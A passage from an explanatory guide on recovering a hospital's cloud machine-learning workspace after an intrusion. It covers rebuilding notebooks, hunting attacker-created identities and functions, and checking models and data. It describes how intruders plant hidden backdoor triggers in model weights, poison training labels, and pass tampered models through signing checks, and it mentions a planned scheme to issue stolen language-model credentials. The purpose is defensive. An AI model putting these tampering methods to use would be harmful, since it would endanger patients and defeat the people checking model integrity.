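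Rebuilding the workspace is therefore safer than cleaning it. The hospital needs an image from before the intrusion, stored where Ines's role couldn't have changed it, and should install updates before connecting the new machine to the network. SageMaker stores start-up scripts in the cloud account, not on the notebook's machine, so a script the intruder altered will also run on the new notebook if staff attach it. Ines's old notebooks and settings files could also have been altered, so they need checking before she copies them across.

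### Searching for new identities and machines

An intruder with enough permissions may no longer need the notebook. In the AWS mining campaign, the attackers created a user that could send email, apparently for phishing, and a function that anyone on the internet could run without logging in. They also turned on termination protection, a setting that prevents accidental deletion, for the machines they had started. Staff had to turn it off before deleting those machines, and an automatic clean-up tool that didn't do this could fail.

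The November 2025 intruder had planned a way to get new credentials for Amazon's language models. A file in the victim's storage described a public function that would apparently have issued them to anyone who opened its web address. The intruder lost access before setting it up. If it had been running, cancelling the stolen keys would have achieved little, because the intruder could have requested more.

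The hospital should use its audit log to list everything the notebook's role created or changed since the intrusion began, then do the same for each new identity in that list. The search has to cover every region, including those the hospital never uses. If the search turns up a new key or user, the hospital has to go back and cancel more credentials, so a second team should start searching while the first rebuilds the notebook.

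### Checking models, data and images

Finally, the hospital has to check what left the workspace while the intruder had access. Sharma and Sedai describe attackers changing a model but keeping its version label and signing it with a legitimate credential, so the release system accepts it as usual. They also found that almost every production pipeline they analysed loaded model files without scanning them. A scan can find malicious programs in a model file, and staff can compare container images with clean copies or rebuild them.

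Altered weights are harder to detect and recover from than altered software. An administrator can replace a server's software with a trusted copy, but a newly trained model may have no trusted copy. Comparing its weights with the previous version's doesn't expose tampering, because training changes them too, and nobody can find an intruder's changes by reading through millions of numbers. Tests can reveal general damage but would miss a hidden trigger, such as a small mark on an X-ray, unless the testers happened to try it.

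The safest course is to go back to a version from before the intrusion and retrain it. For Ines's model this might take a few days, but for a large language model it could cost millions of dollars. Retraining works only if the code and data are clean. If the intruder relabelled some of the X-rays, the new model will learn the same mistakes, so the hospital needs to compare its training set with the original patient records.

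Recovery depends on knowing when the intrusion began. If the hospital's logs go back only three months and the intruder may have been there for a year, the hospital can't be sure which version of the model is safe. Doctors would also have to decide which patients' X-rays to examine again, starting with those the suspect model had cleared.
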